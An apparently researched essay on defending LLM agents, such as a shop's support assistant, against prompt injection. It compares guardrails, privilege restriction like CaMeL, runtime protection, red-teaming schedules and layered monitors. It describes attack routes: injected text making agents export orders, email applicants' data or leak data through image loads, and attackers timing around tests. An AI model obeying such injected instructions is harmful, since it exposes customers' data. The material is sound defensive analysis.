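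A language model can also find and remove injected instructions, as PromptArmor does. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a small comparison in which PromptArmor reduced the attack success rate from 17.5 to 7.5 per cent, while the agent still completed 90 per cent of its tasks. The published rates are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests only about 40 test cases. The result is promising, but the attacks did not adapt to PromptArmor, so it still needs to be tested against attacks that do.

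### False alarms in a million requests

Even a guardrail with good detection can be expensive to operate. Suppose it checks 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. If it detects 95 per cent of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, the daily alarms are

- true alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

Only 95 of about 5,095 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, flag real attacks. Staff would need about 85 hours a day to review every alarm at a minute each, and five attacks would still get through undetected.

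Better detection would hardly change this. A guardrail that caught all 100 attacks would still raise about 5,000 false alarms, and under 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 50, to roughly one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million requests were attacks, as might happen during a mass campaign, the same guardrail would raise 9,500 true alarms and 4,950 false ones, so about two-thirds would be real. Testing a guardrail on equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages therefore makes its alarms look much more reliable than they will be on an ordinary day.

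The false-positive rate may also rise after installation. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) measured how detectors respond when harmless text changes form. One detector flagged 72 per cent of harmless texts when they were wrapped in JSON, a common data format, and 92 per cent when they began like an instruction. Tool results often reach a model as JSON. If the detector flagged 72 per cent of the harmless requests in the example, it would raise about 720,000 false alarms a day.

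The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to flagged requests. If the guardrail blocks them all, the shop turns away about 5,000 legitimate requests a day. The shop could instead let the assistant answer flagged emails using only the public help pages, with no access to orders, and pass anything those pages don't cover to staff. A false alarm then delays a customer, and an attack the guardrail misses still has to get past the policy check on order lookups.

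### Limiting what injected text can cause

The strongest rival view is that detection cannot serve as a security boundary, however few false alarms it raises. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

A model has no separate channel for data, so prompt injection cannot be fixed the way SQL injection can. David C adds that developers can repair an ordinary program that outsiders trick into misusing its authority, but an LLM is an "inherently confusable deputy". Filters that block known phrases do not solve the problem either, because attackers can reword those phrases endlessly.

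He therefore advises developers to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and to ask what it could do. In the worst case, the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Developers should limit those tools with fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement. He recommends a principle from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's.

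This supports the shop's rule that limits lookups to the sender's own orders. It also implies that if the shop cannot confirm who sent the email, the assistant should have access only to the public help pages.

The argument depends on the requirement that a boundary hold against someone who knows how it works and can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in tests of coding agents, where attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63.0 per cent with 100. Such resistance prevents many incidents, but it does not meet that requirement.

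David C recommends marking outside text as data, which makes injection harder, and logging failed tool calls to detect attacks, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may be visible. He warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves.

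### How CaMeL separates control from data

A restriction on order lookups suits an assistant with two tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the same idea to agents with many tools and changing tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it as a version of Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. If the shop used it to answer questions about deliveries, one email would go through these steps:

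1. A privileged model reads only the trusted request, which is the shop's instruction to answer delivery questions. It writes a short Python program that extracts the order number from the email, looks up the order and sends the delivery date to the sender.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the order number. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It gives each value a label that records where the value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
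4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The audit paragraph reaches only the quarantined model. It may cause that model to return the wrong order number, but it cannot make the program export all orders, because the program contains no such step. If the wrong number belongs to another customer, the label on the order lists that customer, not the attacker, as a permitted reader, so the policy blocks the details from being sent.

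This protection limits the agent's actions, but injected text can still distort a summary that the quarantined model writes. The protection can also fail when agents call one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read job applications from a database and another sent messages. Each agent used CaMeL separately, without extra data policies. A coordinating agent put the summary of the applications into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database then made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

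Such failures were rare in the team's wider tests. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent of the time with CaMeL in each agent. The rate fell to zero when the team kept trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate channels between agents.

The larger drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, though estimates of the loss differ greatly. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the CaMeL team's own test on AgentDojo, the agent completed 77 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent with no defence. No injection of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded, but the agent used nearly three times as many tokens.

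CaMeL did much worse in an independent test with weaker models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it with 15 downloadable models, 13 of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against the undefended agents. But the agents completed just 24.9 per cent of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, down from 59.4 per cent without it. Many of the small models could not write a working program, and one model's programs failed to run in 68 per cent of cases.

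Stronger models may avoid most of that loss, but the CapLite tests give no evidence that they are also better at writing other kinds of security rule. Progent asks the agent's model to write the list of privileges that Progent then enforces. These lists let 676 attacks through. Within two model families, the larger models let more through because they followed injected instructions more readily and their lists did not make up for it.

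Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, instead derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. It allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other detail that determines whom or what the action affects. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1 per cent of ordinary tasks. The shop's assistant has a fixed job, so a developer can write the necessary rule by hand and avoid both problems.

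### Why useful agents resist narrow permissions

Critics of restriction reply that people want agents because agents can work out the steps of a task as they go. An agent buying something online may find at the checkout that it has to log in, and then that it needs a code from the user's email. If its plan forbids these steps because nobody listed them in advance, the agent can't complete the purchase.

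*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task required the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. By the paper's count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, so AgentDojo may understate the drawbacks of strict planning.

With CaMeL, agents completed none of the AgentDyn tasks on any of the four models in the main comparison. The GPT-4o agent completed 53.3 per cent of tasks undefended, 30.0 per cent with DRIFT and 6.7 per cent with Progent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 25.0 per cent under Progent, less than half its undefended rate.

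Detection did not solve the problem either. ProtectAI reduced GPT-4o's result to zero and PIGuard reduced it to 10.0 per cent, because neither could reliably distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard 2, another classifier, preserved the agent's usefulness when there was no attack, but 27.2 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 37.8 per cent without it. These attacks were fixed, so an adaptive attacker might have done better.

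Injection is also most dangerous on the tasks that need the broadest permissions. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left for outside text to decide. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 17.3 per cent of cases when the request specified everything, and in 54.2 per cent when it told the agent to do whatever a document said. Progent, DRIFT and the newer ROPE kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of task. On many of the open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read information, which presumably leaves some of those tasks unfinished. ROPE instead accepts a sensitive detail, such as a recipient, only if it can trace it to the user.

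Restricting permissions can also be difficult when an agent works through a shell. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to such agents and tested them with five models. Neither control produced a detectable reduction in attack success compared with no defense, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. One likely explanation is that a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so an agent with permission to use it is barely restricted.

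The critics are right about general-purpose agents, at least with current designs. Their argument is much weaker for the shop's assistant. A customer who writes about a parcel needs information about her own order, so she loses nothing if the assistant can look up only that order. The shop would lose some convenience in unusual cases, such as questions about a gift someone else bought, but staff can handle those.

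A person can also grant extra permission during a task. Li and colleagues told their agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so their results do not measure how much usefulness this would recover. Xu and colleagues counted any unanswered request for confirmation as a failure, and such requests accounted for 8 to 12 per cent of CapLite's failures. Approval would therefore help with some tasks, but most of the failures had other causes.

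### Flowise and GrafanaGhost, layer by layer

OWASP's *GenAI Exploit Round-up Report Q1 2026* (2026) describes two cases from April 2026 that show how differently the same controls would work against the two families of attack.

Flowise is a platform for building LLM applications with little code. One of its components, CustomMCP, connects an application to outside tools and takes its settings as text. A flaw in CustomMCP, CVE-2025-59528, let an attacker put JavaScript in those settings, which the server would then run. On 7 April, news outlets reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw, when 12,000 to 15,000 copies of Flowise were reachable from the internet. Version 3.0.6 fixes the flaw, but OWASP does not say how many of those copies had the update.

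GrafanaGhost affected the AI features of Grafana, which companies use to display data about their systems and business. Researchers disclosed on the same day that injected text could make these features send sensitive data to an attacker's server by loading an outside image. OWASP says a patch was acknowledged on 8 April. Its entry describes a demonstration by researchers and does not report any criminal use.

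The next table considers what each control might have done. Every entry is an inference from OWASP's short descriptions, not a test result.

| Control | Flowise | GrafanaGhost |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail on text entering the model | No effect, as the attack does not go through the model | Might catch familiar wording, but an attacker could reword it |
| Web application firewall | Might block known exploit code, unless the attacker re-encoded it | Unlikely to help if the injection resembled ordinary data |
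| RASP | Might block a system command, but miss code that only reads data inside the application | Might block the image request if the server made it and a hook covered it |
| Limits on the model's tools | No effect on the code | Might help if the policy treated loading an image as sending data |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Would not stop the code, but might keep stolen data from leaving | Might block the image request, wherever the limit applied |
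| Software update | Removes the flaw | Removes the known route |

CaMeL probably would not have stopped the Flowise attack, because the attacker did not need to manipulate a model. A company that restricted its agents' tools but neglected its software would still have been exposed. RASP might have helped, though the JANUS results suggest that this would depend on whether its hooks covered the attack's route. The JANUS tests covered only Java and PHP applications, while the Flowise attack ran JavaScript.

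Limits on outgoing connections might have reduced the damage in both cases. OWASP recommends them for Flowise, along with running its code in a restricted environment. The NCSC's argument therefore applies to the server as well as the model, because a server that can contact only a short list of addresses is less useful to an attacker, whether they got in through a malicious prompt or malicious code.

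### A trial that would settle the dispute

Published tests differ in their models, tasks and attackers, so supporters of each approach can find results that favor it. For example, CaMeL appears to have little downside on AgentDojo with a strong model, but it looks useless on AgentDyn. PIGuard looks perfect only in tests where the attacker doesn't adapt.

A fair trial would use one model and two applications. The first could be a support assistant with a narrow job, like the shop's, and the second an office agent that handles open-ended requests. The organisers would build four versions of each application, one with no added defence, one with guardrails, one with RASP, and one with restricted permissions. Specialists in each approach would get the same time and money to configure their version.

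The defences must be compared at equal usefulness. Before any attacks, each team would adjust its defence on a sample of real requests until the application completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks that the undefended version completed, so that no team could win by blocking legitimate work. If a team could not reach 90 per cent, the organisers would report that its approach had failed for that kind of application.

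Outside attackers would then receive a full description of each defence, the same number of attempts and a payment for every success. They would use both prompt injection and software flaws that the defending teams had not seen. The organisers would judge success from database and network logs, and would record delays, false positives and the hours staff spent on alarms.

The case for detection would be strong if guardrails let through no more prompt injections than restricted permissions did in both applications. The case for restriction would be strong if restricted permissions stopped far more injections and still reached 90 per cent in the office agent. On present evidence, restriction will most likely do clearly better than detection in the support assistant but fail to reach 90 per cent in the office agent, while RASP will help only against attacks on software flaws.

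## How often to red-team a deployed application

The evidence for retesting after changes is much stronger than the evidence for retesting at any fixed interval. A red-team result stops applying when the application or the attacks against it change, which may happen the same day or not for a year. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) therefore warns against discounting a result based on its age alone.

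Red-teaming on a fixed schedule is still useful because companies don't hear about every change. The online shop controls its own prompt and tools, but suppliers can alter the model or an outside tool without telling it, and attackers can learn new techniques without the shop knowing.

### Changes the owner makes

The shop's developers know when they edit the prompt, add a tool, connect a data source or widen a permission, so they can retest straight away, and they rarely need to repeat every test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update requires rechecking only the claims whose conditions it changes, and that testers can often reuse their task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts. For example, if the shop adds a refund tool, it needs to rerun its tests of what an injected email can achieve, because the email can now cause a refund,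 but its earlier test of the database account's permissions is still valid.

Results also transfer poorly between kinds of work. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts in a coding environment. It also reports that the same model's results differed by an order of magnitude between settings, and that attacks succeeded much more often in browsing than in coding. A shop that lets its email assistant browse the web should therefore test browsing separately.

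Even a trivial edit to the system prompt can affect a result. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed only the date in the prompt. A monitor that reads the model's internal signals usually missed 2.4 per cent of harmful prompts, but 3.7 to 4.4 per cent under the plausible dates that affected the model most. The date had no detectable effect on how often the model refused safe prompts.

The date also affected whether stored jailbreaks still worked. An old attack in a regression suite may fail because the date has changed, even though nobody has fixed the flaw. The shop should store the full prompt, including the date, with each attack and rerun the attack with both the old date and the current one.

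When developers change the model and the prompt together, they cannot tell which change caused a new failure. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates this as the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change separately before testing the combination.

### New versions of the model

A newer model may be safer, but the improvement depends on the attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a test of indirect injections in which the attacker had 15 attempts. The success rate fell from 5.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent against Opus 5, but only from 20.8 per cent against GPT-5.5 to 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI had reported one-sixth as many failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own test of direct injections. The shop could have upgraded because of OpenAI's figure and gained almost no extra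 protection against indirect injection, its main risk.

Jailbreak studies disagree about whether newer models are harder to attack. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 known methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally worked less well on newer ones. *PandaGuard* (2025) covered more model families and found no consistent improvement, with Qwen3 sometimes less safe than Qwen2.5. Both can be right, since developers may train new models against published attacks without making them safer in other ways. The shop can't tell from either study whether its next upgrade will help.

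Suppliers can also change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently referred to. One general name, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented releases in 19 months, or about one every two months. A customer who tested it once and never checked the release notes could have been relying on results from several versions earlier.

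The shop can request a dated version of the model instead of a general name. This helps, but Abraham and Bucknall found no company that let outsiders confirm that the model it served was the one in its safety report. Guardrails may also differ between services. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so test results from one service may not apply to the same model on the other.

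Unannounced changes are hard to prove from outside. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 coding prompts to several Claude models and ran each prompt three to five times. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but with so few runs it may have been chance. They also cite an older study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. That figure doesn't measure whether the code was secure, and the model is long out of date.

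*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that one failed test proves little because two runs of an unchanged model can give different results. Testers need to measure how much results normally vary before they can recognise a real change.

### Changes in outside tools

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting LLM applications to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through MCP. The shop might use one to get tracking data from a courier.

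In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the official registry of 21,643 MCP servers. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or network address. About 4 per cent had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of those moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review at installation could be out of date the same day.

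These figures leave out servers with only one version, so they make the registry look less stable than it is for a typical user. The servers that changed make up about 21 per cent of the whole registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found that three-quarters of entries never changed, while the busiest 5 per cent accounted for 61 per cent of all changes. Only 11.9 per cent of entries changed within 30 days. New entries changed about three times as often in their first week as in their tenth.

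Checking every tool at the same interval would therefore waste effort on the stable ones and be too slow for the rest. Bharti recommends storing a fingerprint of each description, rechecking the description as soon as its fingerprint changes, and periodically reviewing the whole catalogue. Focusing on the servers that changed most in the past works less well, because roughly half of the entries that change are new and have no history.

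Both studies cover what servers advertise, not what their tools do. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. Seven tools began returning different results, although no server's recorded version number changed. The study did not establish whether the changes were harmful. Still, the shop can't rely on the courier's version number to detect such changes, so it should regularly send a few calls with known answers.

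### Changes in attackers' knowledge

An application can become less safe even if nobody changes it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks. When an attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 30.66 per cent against the most resistant agent, which ran on Sonnet 5, and to 95.41 per cent against the weakest. Monthly reruns of the original injections would have kept showing a low rate.

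Attackers do not seem to run out of ideas quickly either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts until the contest ended. Many of these may have exploited the same few weaknesses, so the count does not show how many separate flaws remained. The organisers hope to update the contest every quarter because they expect a fixed set of attacks to become obsolete.

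These studies show how much an attacker gains from extra attempts, but not how much attackers improve in a month. They give the shop good reason to look for new attacks regularly, but they don't show how often it should do so.

### What published schedules recommend

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* recommends specific intervals for testing agents as a reasonable starting point, and advises testers to add new attacks each time. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* bases the interval on each agent's risk, without giving a number.

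Older rules for penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break into a system, provide a comparison. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that handle card data, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial firms. DORA's most demanding exercise is threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attacks on live systems.

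| Source | Routine testing | Testing after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Every three months for high-risk agents, every six months for lower-risk ones | After significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new MCP connection |
| AWS | Automated scans on a schedule, with human exercises at an interval that suits the risk | Automated scans on every deployment |
| PCI DSS | Penetration tests at least every 12 months | After significant changes |
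| DORA | Tests at least yearly for systems that support critical or important functions, and threat-led tests at least every three years for selected firms | Regulators can alter the three-year interval to suit a firm's risk |

None of these intervals comes with measurements showing that it prevents more harm than a longer or shorter one. Microsoft and AWS, which both sell tools that run the tests, cite no outcome data. PCI DSS and DORA set legal or contractual minimums, but neither was designed for prompts and models that change every few weeks. A company can comply with both and still leave a new flaw open for most of a year.

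Organizations may test less often than advised. Help Net Security's *Training an AI agent to attack LLM applications like a real adversary* (2026) says a security team with 500 applications may test each one once a year or less. The article covers a product launch by Novee, which sells automated testing, and gives no survey data for the claim.

### A simple model of the best interval

A company that can estimate what its flaws and tests cost can set a better red-teaming schedule than one it copies. The model below is an illustration with invented figures, not a published method.

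Suppose new flaws arise at a steady rate of *r* per week and each open flaw causes expected harm of *h* per week. A test takes place every *T* weeks, costs *c* and finds each open flaw with probability *d*. Developers immediately fix whatever it finds.

On average, a flaw arises halfway between two tests, so it waits *T*/2 weeks for the next one. It takes an average of 1/*d* tests to find the flaw, which adds 1/*d* − 1 full intervals. The flaw therefore stays open for *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) weeks, and the total weekly cost of testing and harm is

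*c*/*T* + *r*·*h*·*T*·(1/*d* − 1/2)

Longer intervals reduce the cost of testing but increase the harm. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(*c* / (*r*·*h*·(1/*d* − 1/2)))

If a test costs $8,000, a flaw arises every ten weeks (*r* = 0.1) and each open flaw costs $10,000 a week, the best interval between tests is four weeks if each test finds every flaw, and about 2.3 weeks if it finds each flaw half the time. A less reliable test should run more often because it takes more runs to catch each flaw.

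Runtime protection has the opposite effect. If it cuts weekly harm by 75 per cent, the best interval between tests doubles. With the perfect test, it goes from four weeks to eight. The shop would need evidence from its own application that the protection reduces harm that much.

Small errors in the interval matter little, but larger ones are expensive. With the perfect test, testing every four weeks costs $4,000 a week in total, while testing every two or eight weeks costs $5,000. The total rises to about $7,100 a week for quarterly testing and $13,300 for testing every six months.

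Quarterly testing would be best if each open flaw cost about $950 a week instead of $10,000, and half-yearly testing if it cost about $240. Microsoft's intervals could therefore be right for many agents, but a company can't tell without knowing its own costs.

### Where the assumptions fail

**Unknown rates.** Suppose the shop finds five new flaws in its first year. Even if its tests missed nothing, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.22 per week, so the best testing interval could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 7.2 weeks. The harm is harder to estimate. If an open flaw could cost anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000 a week, the best interval varies by a factor of ten. The shop should then use the formula to compare options, not to get a precise answer.

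If repairs take three weeks, each flaw costs another $30,000, which averages $3,000 a week, however often the shop tests. Cutting the repair time to one week would save $2,000 a week. That is twice the saving from testing every four weeks instead of every eight, so a team with a backlog of known flaws should usually hire a developer before it buys more tests.

A test that finds half of all flaws may have an even chance of finding each one, or it may always find the same half and never the other. In the first case, the shop should test every 2.3 weeks. In the second, the best interval rises to 5.7 weeks, because extra tests help with only half of the flaws. The flaws the test can't find accumulate. After a year, two or three of them would be open, costing about $26,000 a week, and only a different kind of test would find them.

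The shop can check which case it faces by running the test twice on the same version. If each run has a 50% chance of finding each flaw, the second run should find about half of what the first one missed. If the second run finds nothing new, the shop should change the test method.

Published attack rates suggest real tests fall between these extremes. The success rates already mentioned for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were 4.7 per cent for one attempt and 63 per cent for 100, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 33.6 per cent for ten. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be about 38 per cent for ten attempts and over 99 per cent for 100. Repetition helped the attackers a great deal, but with diminishing returns.

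If the shop tests on the first day of every four-week period, an attacker who knows the schedule can plant a false returns policy on the second day and leave it in place for nearly four weeks. Testing on a random day in each period would cut that to about two and a half weeks on average, even if the attacker chose the best moment to start. This works only if outsiders can't tell when a test has taken place.

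The model also assumes that flaws arise steadily, whereas they probably cluster around changes. A test the day after a new tool goes live may catch several flaws, while a test in a month with few changes may find none. A sensible plan therefore combines scheduled tests with tests triggered by changes.

### A plan for the support assistant

The shop could divide the work by cost. The plan below uses the invented figures above and assumes that the policy check on order lookups cuts the weekly harm of an open flaw from $10,000 to $2,500.

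| Work | When | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite and 1,000 ordinary requests | On every change and every night | Catch old failures and unannounced changes |
| Automated search for new attacks | Every two weeks, on a random day | Find weaknesses that the stored attacks miss |
| Exercise by human testers | Every six months | Find flaws that software doesn't look for |
| Targeted retest | After any event in the next table | Check the claims that the event has reopened |

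Suppose the checks on every change immediately catch half of the new flaws. That leaves 0.05 flaws per week, of which the automated search could find 0.04 and only people could find the other 0.01. If each automated search costs $1,000, including staff time to review the results, and has a 30 per cent chance of finding each flaw it is able to detect, the best interval between searches is about 1.9 weeks.

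A human exercise might cost $20,000 and find 70 per cent of the remaining flaws. The formula gives a best interval of about 29 weeks, or roughly two exercises a year. But skilled testers may find ways around the policy check, in which case the full $10,000 of weekly harm applies and the interval falls to about 15 weeks. The shop could start with half-yearly exercises and switch to quarterly ones if the testers get past the policy check.

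The nightly run needs a simple measure of change. *RADE* (2026) proposes the share of requests for which two versions produce different outcomes, such as answering, refusing, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. The shop should first run the unchanged assistant on several nights. If about 8 of its 1,000 requests normally change outcome, 12 changes after an update are weak evidence of a problem, but 60 need an explanation.

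This measure misses changes within the same kind of outcome. If the assistant still answers a question about a parcel but includes another customer's address, the outcome counts as unchanged. The nightly run should also compare the recipient and customer number in every tool call, and treat even one call for someone else's orders as a failure, whatever the overall rate.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting evaluations in which evaluators state in advance which events will make them reconsider a result. The shop might list the following events.

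| Event | What to retest | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or wider permission | The permission itself, then new injections that try to misuse it | Before release |
| New system prompt | The regression suite and a sample of new injections | Before release |
| New data source | Instructions and false facts planted in that source | Before release |
| New model version | The regression suite and a full automated search, on both the old and the new model | Before the switch |
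| Unusual number of changed outcomes overnight | The regression suite several times, then an automated search if the change persists | Within two days |
| Changed description, host or test result for an outside tool | That tool, which stays blocked until somebody has reviewed it | Before further use |
| Newly published attack | A version adapted to the shop's emails and tools | Within a week |
| Real or suspected attack | The same attack and close variants of it | Immediately |

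The rule for outside tools follows Kraishan's recommendation that applications record each tool's host and alert the user if the host changes. The rule will sometimes interrupt service for a harmless update. The shop can accept that for a courier's tracking tool, since staff can look up parcels by hand for an hour.

Some triggers will be too frequent for a full search each time. If developers edit the prompt three times a week, for example, they could run the regression suite and a few hundred new attacks overnight instead. They can skip a scheduled search if they have just run a full one after a model upgrade.

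### Data that would justify one interval over another

The shop could replace most of the invented figures within a year or two by keeping better records. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends recording how many separate, confirmed flaws a method finds per unit of time, how often testers can reproduce them, and how many reports are false. The interval model also needs the dates when each flaw arose, was found and was fixed.

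Testers can often work out when a flaw appeared by running the successful attack against older versions of the application, if the operator has kept the old prompts, code and tool settings. Some dates will remain uncertain because testers can't rerun the attack on a hosted model that its provider has withdrawn.

A developer can estimate how many flaws a test misses by planting known ones in copies of the assistant without telling the testers. One copy might accept order lookups without a customer number, and another might trust a forged sender address. If the testers find six of ten such flaws, the detection rate for flaws of that kind is about 60 per cent. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the rate for natural flaws is probably lower.

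A single shop has too few flaws to compare testing intervals reliably, but a company that hosts thousands of agents could randomly assign similar ones to testing every 4 or every 13 weeks for a year. It would run the same checks on changes in both groups, give every agent the same thorough test at the end, and compare how long serious flaws stayed open and how much harm they caused. With a perfect test, the model predicts that flaws would stay open for an average of 2 weeks in the first group and 6.5 in the second. At $8,000 a test, the shorter interval costs about $72,000 more per agent each year, so it is justified only if it prevents at least that much harm.

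## Whether combined layers fail together

No defence described so far stops every attack, and no testing schedule finds every flaw, so the usual advice is to combine several defences. An attacker then has to get past all of them. If the online shop puts a guardrail in front of its policy check, the audit email succeeds only if it gets past the guardrail and produces an order lookup that the policy allows.

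*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and sets out the arithmetic. If layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets through is the product of their miss rates. Two defences that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together let through 1 per cent. If both miss the same attacks, they let through 10 per cent, and the second defence adds cost but no protection.

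Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that two layers both miss as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same attacks. If both miss rates are 10 per cent and the correlation is 0.4, 4.6 per cent of attacks get through both layers, more than four times the 1 per cent expected if the failures were independent.

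### Why separate defences miss the same attack

Two guardrails from different vendors may have been trained on the same public collections of injections, so an email unlike anything in those collections could pass both. The risk is greater if the shop uses one model as both assistant and judge. If a paragraph misleads the assistant into treating an audit as under way, it may also mislead a second copy of the same model that the application uses to check whether the export is legitimate.

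Layers can also share a process. If an update stops the security library from loading, the shop loses both its database hook and its tool-call policy, even without an attack. A gap in the threat model has a similar effect. If nobody listed the courier's tracking messages as a possible source of injections, the shop probably neither scans them nor restricts what the assistant may do after reading one.

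One failure can also make the next more likely. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), a model refused an attack every time until its memory contained a record of a successful one. The attack then worked 35 per cent of the time. Adding a warning label to the memory restored the refusals. The researchers chose a case in which labels made an unusually large difference, so labels probably help less elsewhere.

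Layers can fail together even when they share no components, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each of two layers misses 55 per cent of the hard attacks and 5 per cent of the rest. Each layer then misses 10 per cent overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both layers miss the same 3.25 per cent of attacks, most of them hard ones.

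### Measurements of joint failure

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as system commands, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The others were LLM judges, which read the action and return a verdict. The table compares two pairs of layers, counting a referral to a human reviewer as a catch.

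| Pair | Missed by each alone (%) | Joint misses if independent (%) | Joint misses measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an LLM judge | 13.4 and 10.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Two LLM judges | 10.5 and 10.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

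Using judges from different vendors made little difference. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs from a single vendor. Yang estimates that difficulty explains 32 to 62 per cent of the overlap, depending on the method.

Whether referrals to a person count as catches can change which layer looks best. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if those referrals count as catches and 9.8 per cent if they don't. An organisation with nobody on duty overnight should use the second figure unless its system blocks referred actions that nobody reviews.

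Yang added a fourth layer to each possible stack of three judges. On this stricter count, the fixed rules caught 86 of the actions the stacks had missed, while the remaining judge caught 22. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but the larger set caught no more of the stacks' misses than the original one.

This is good evidence for mixing kinds of defence, but it doesn't show that the layers fail independently, because the attacks did not adapt to the defences and the project that built the rule layer also supplied the main test cases. On another team's test set, combinations of rules and a judge fell only about midway between complete overlap and independence. A layer can also be weak even if it fails independently, and the rules missed 52.9 per cent of dangerous actions in the part of the main test collection that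 covers cloud services and similar systems.

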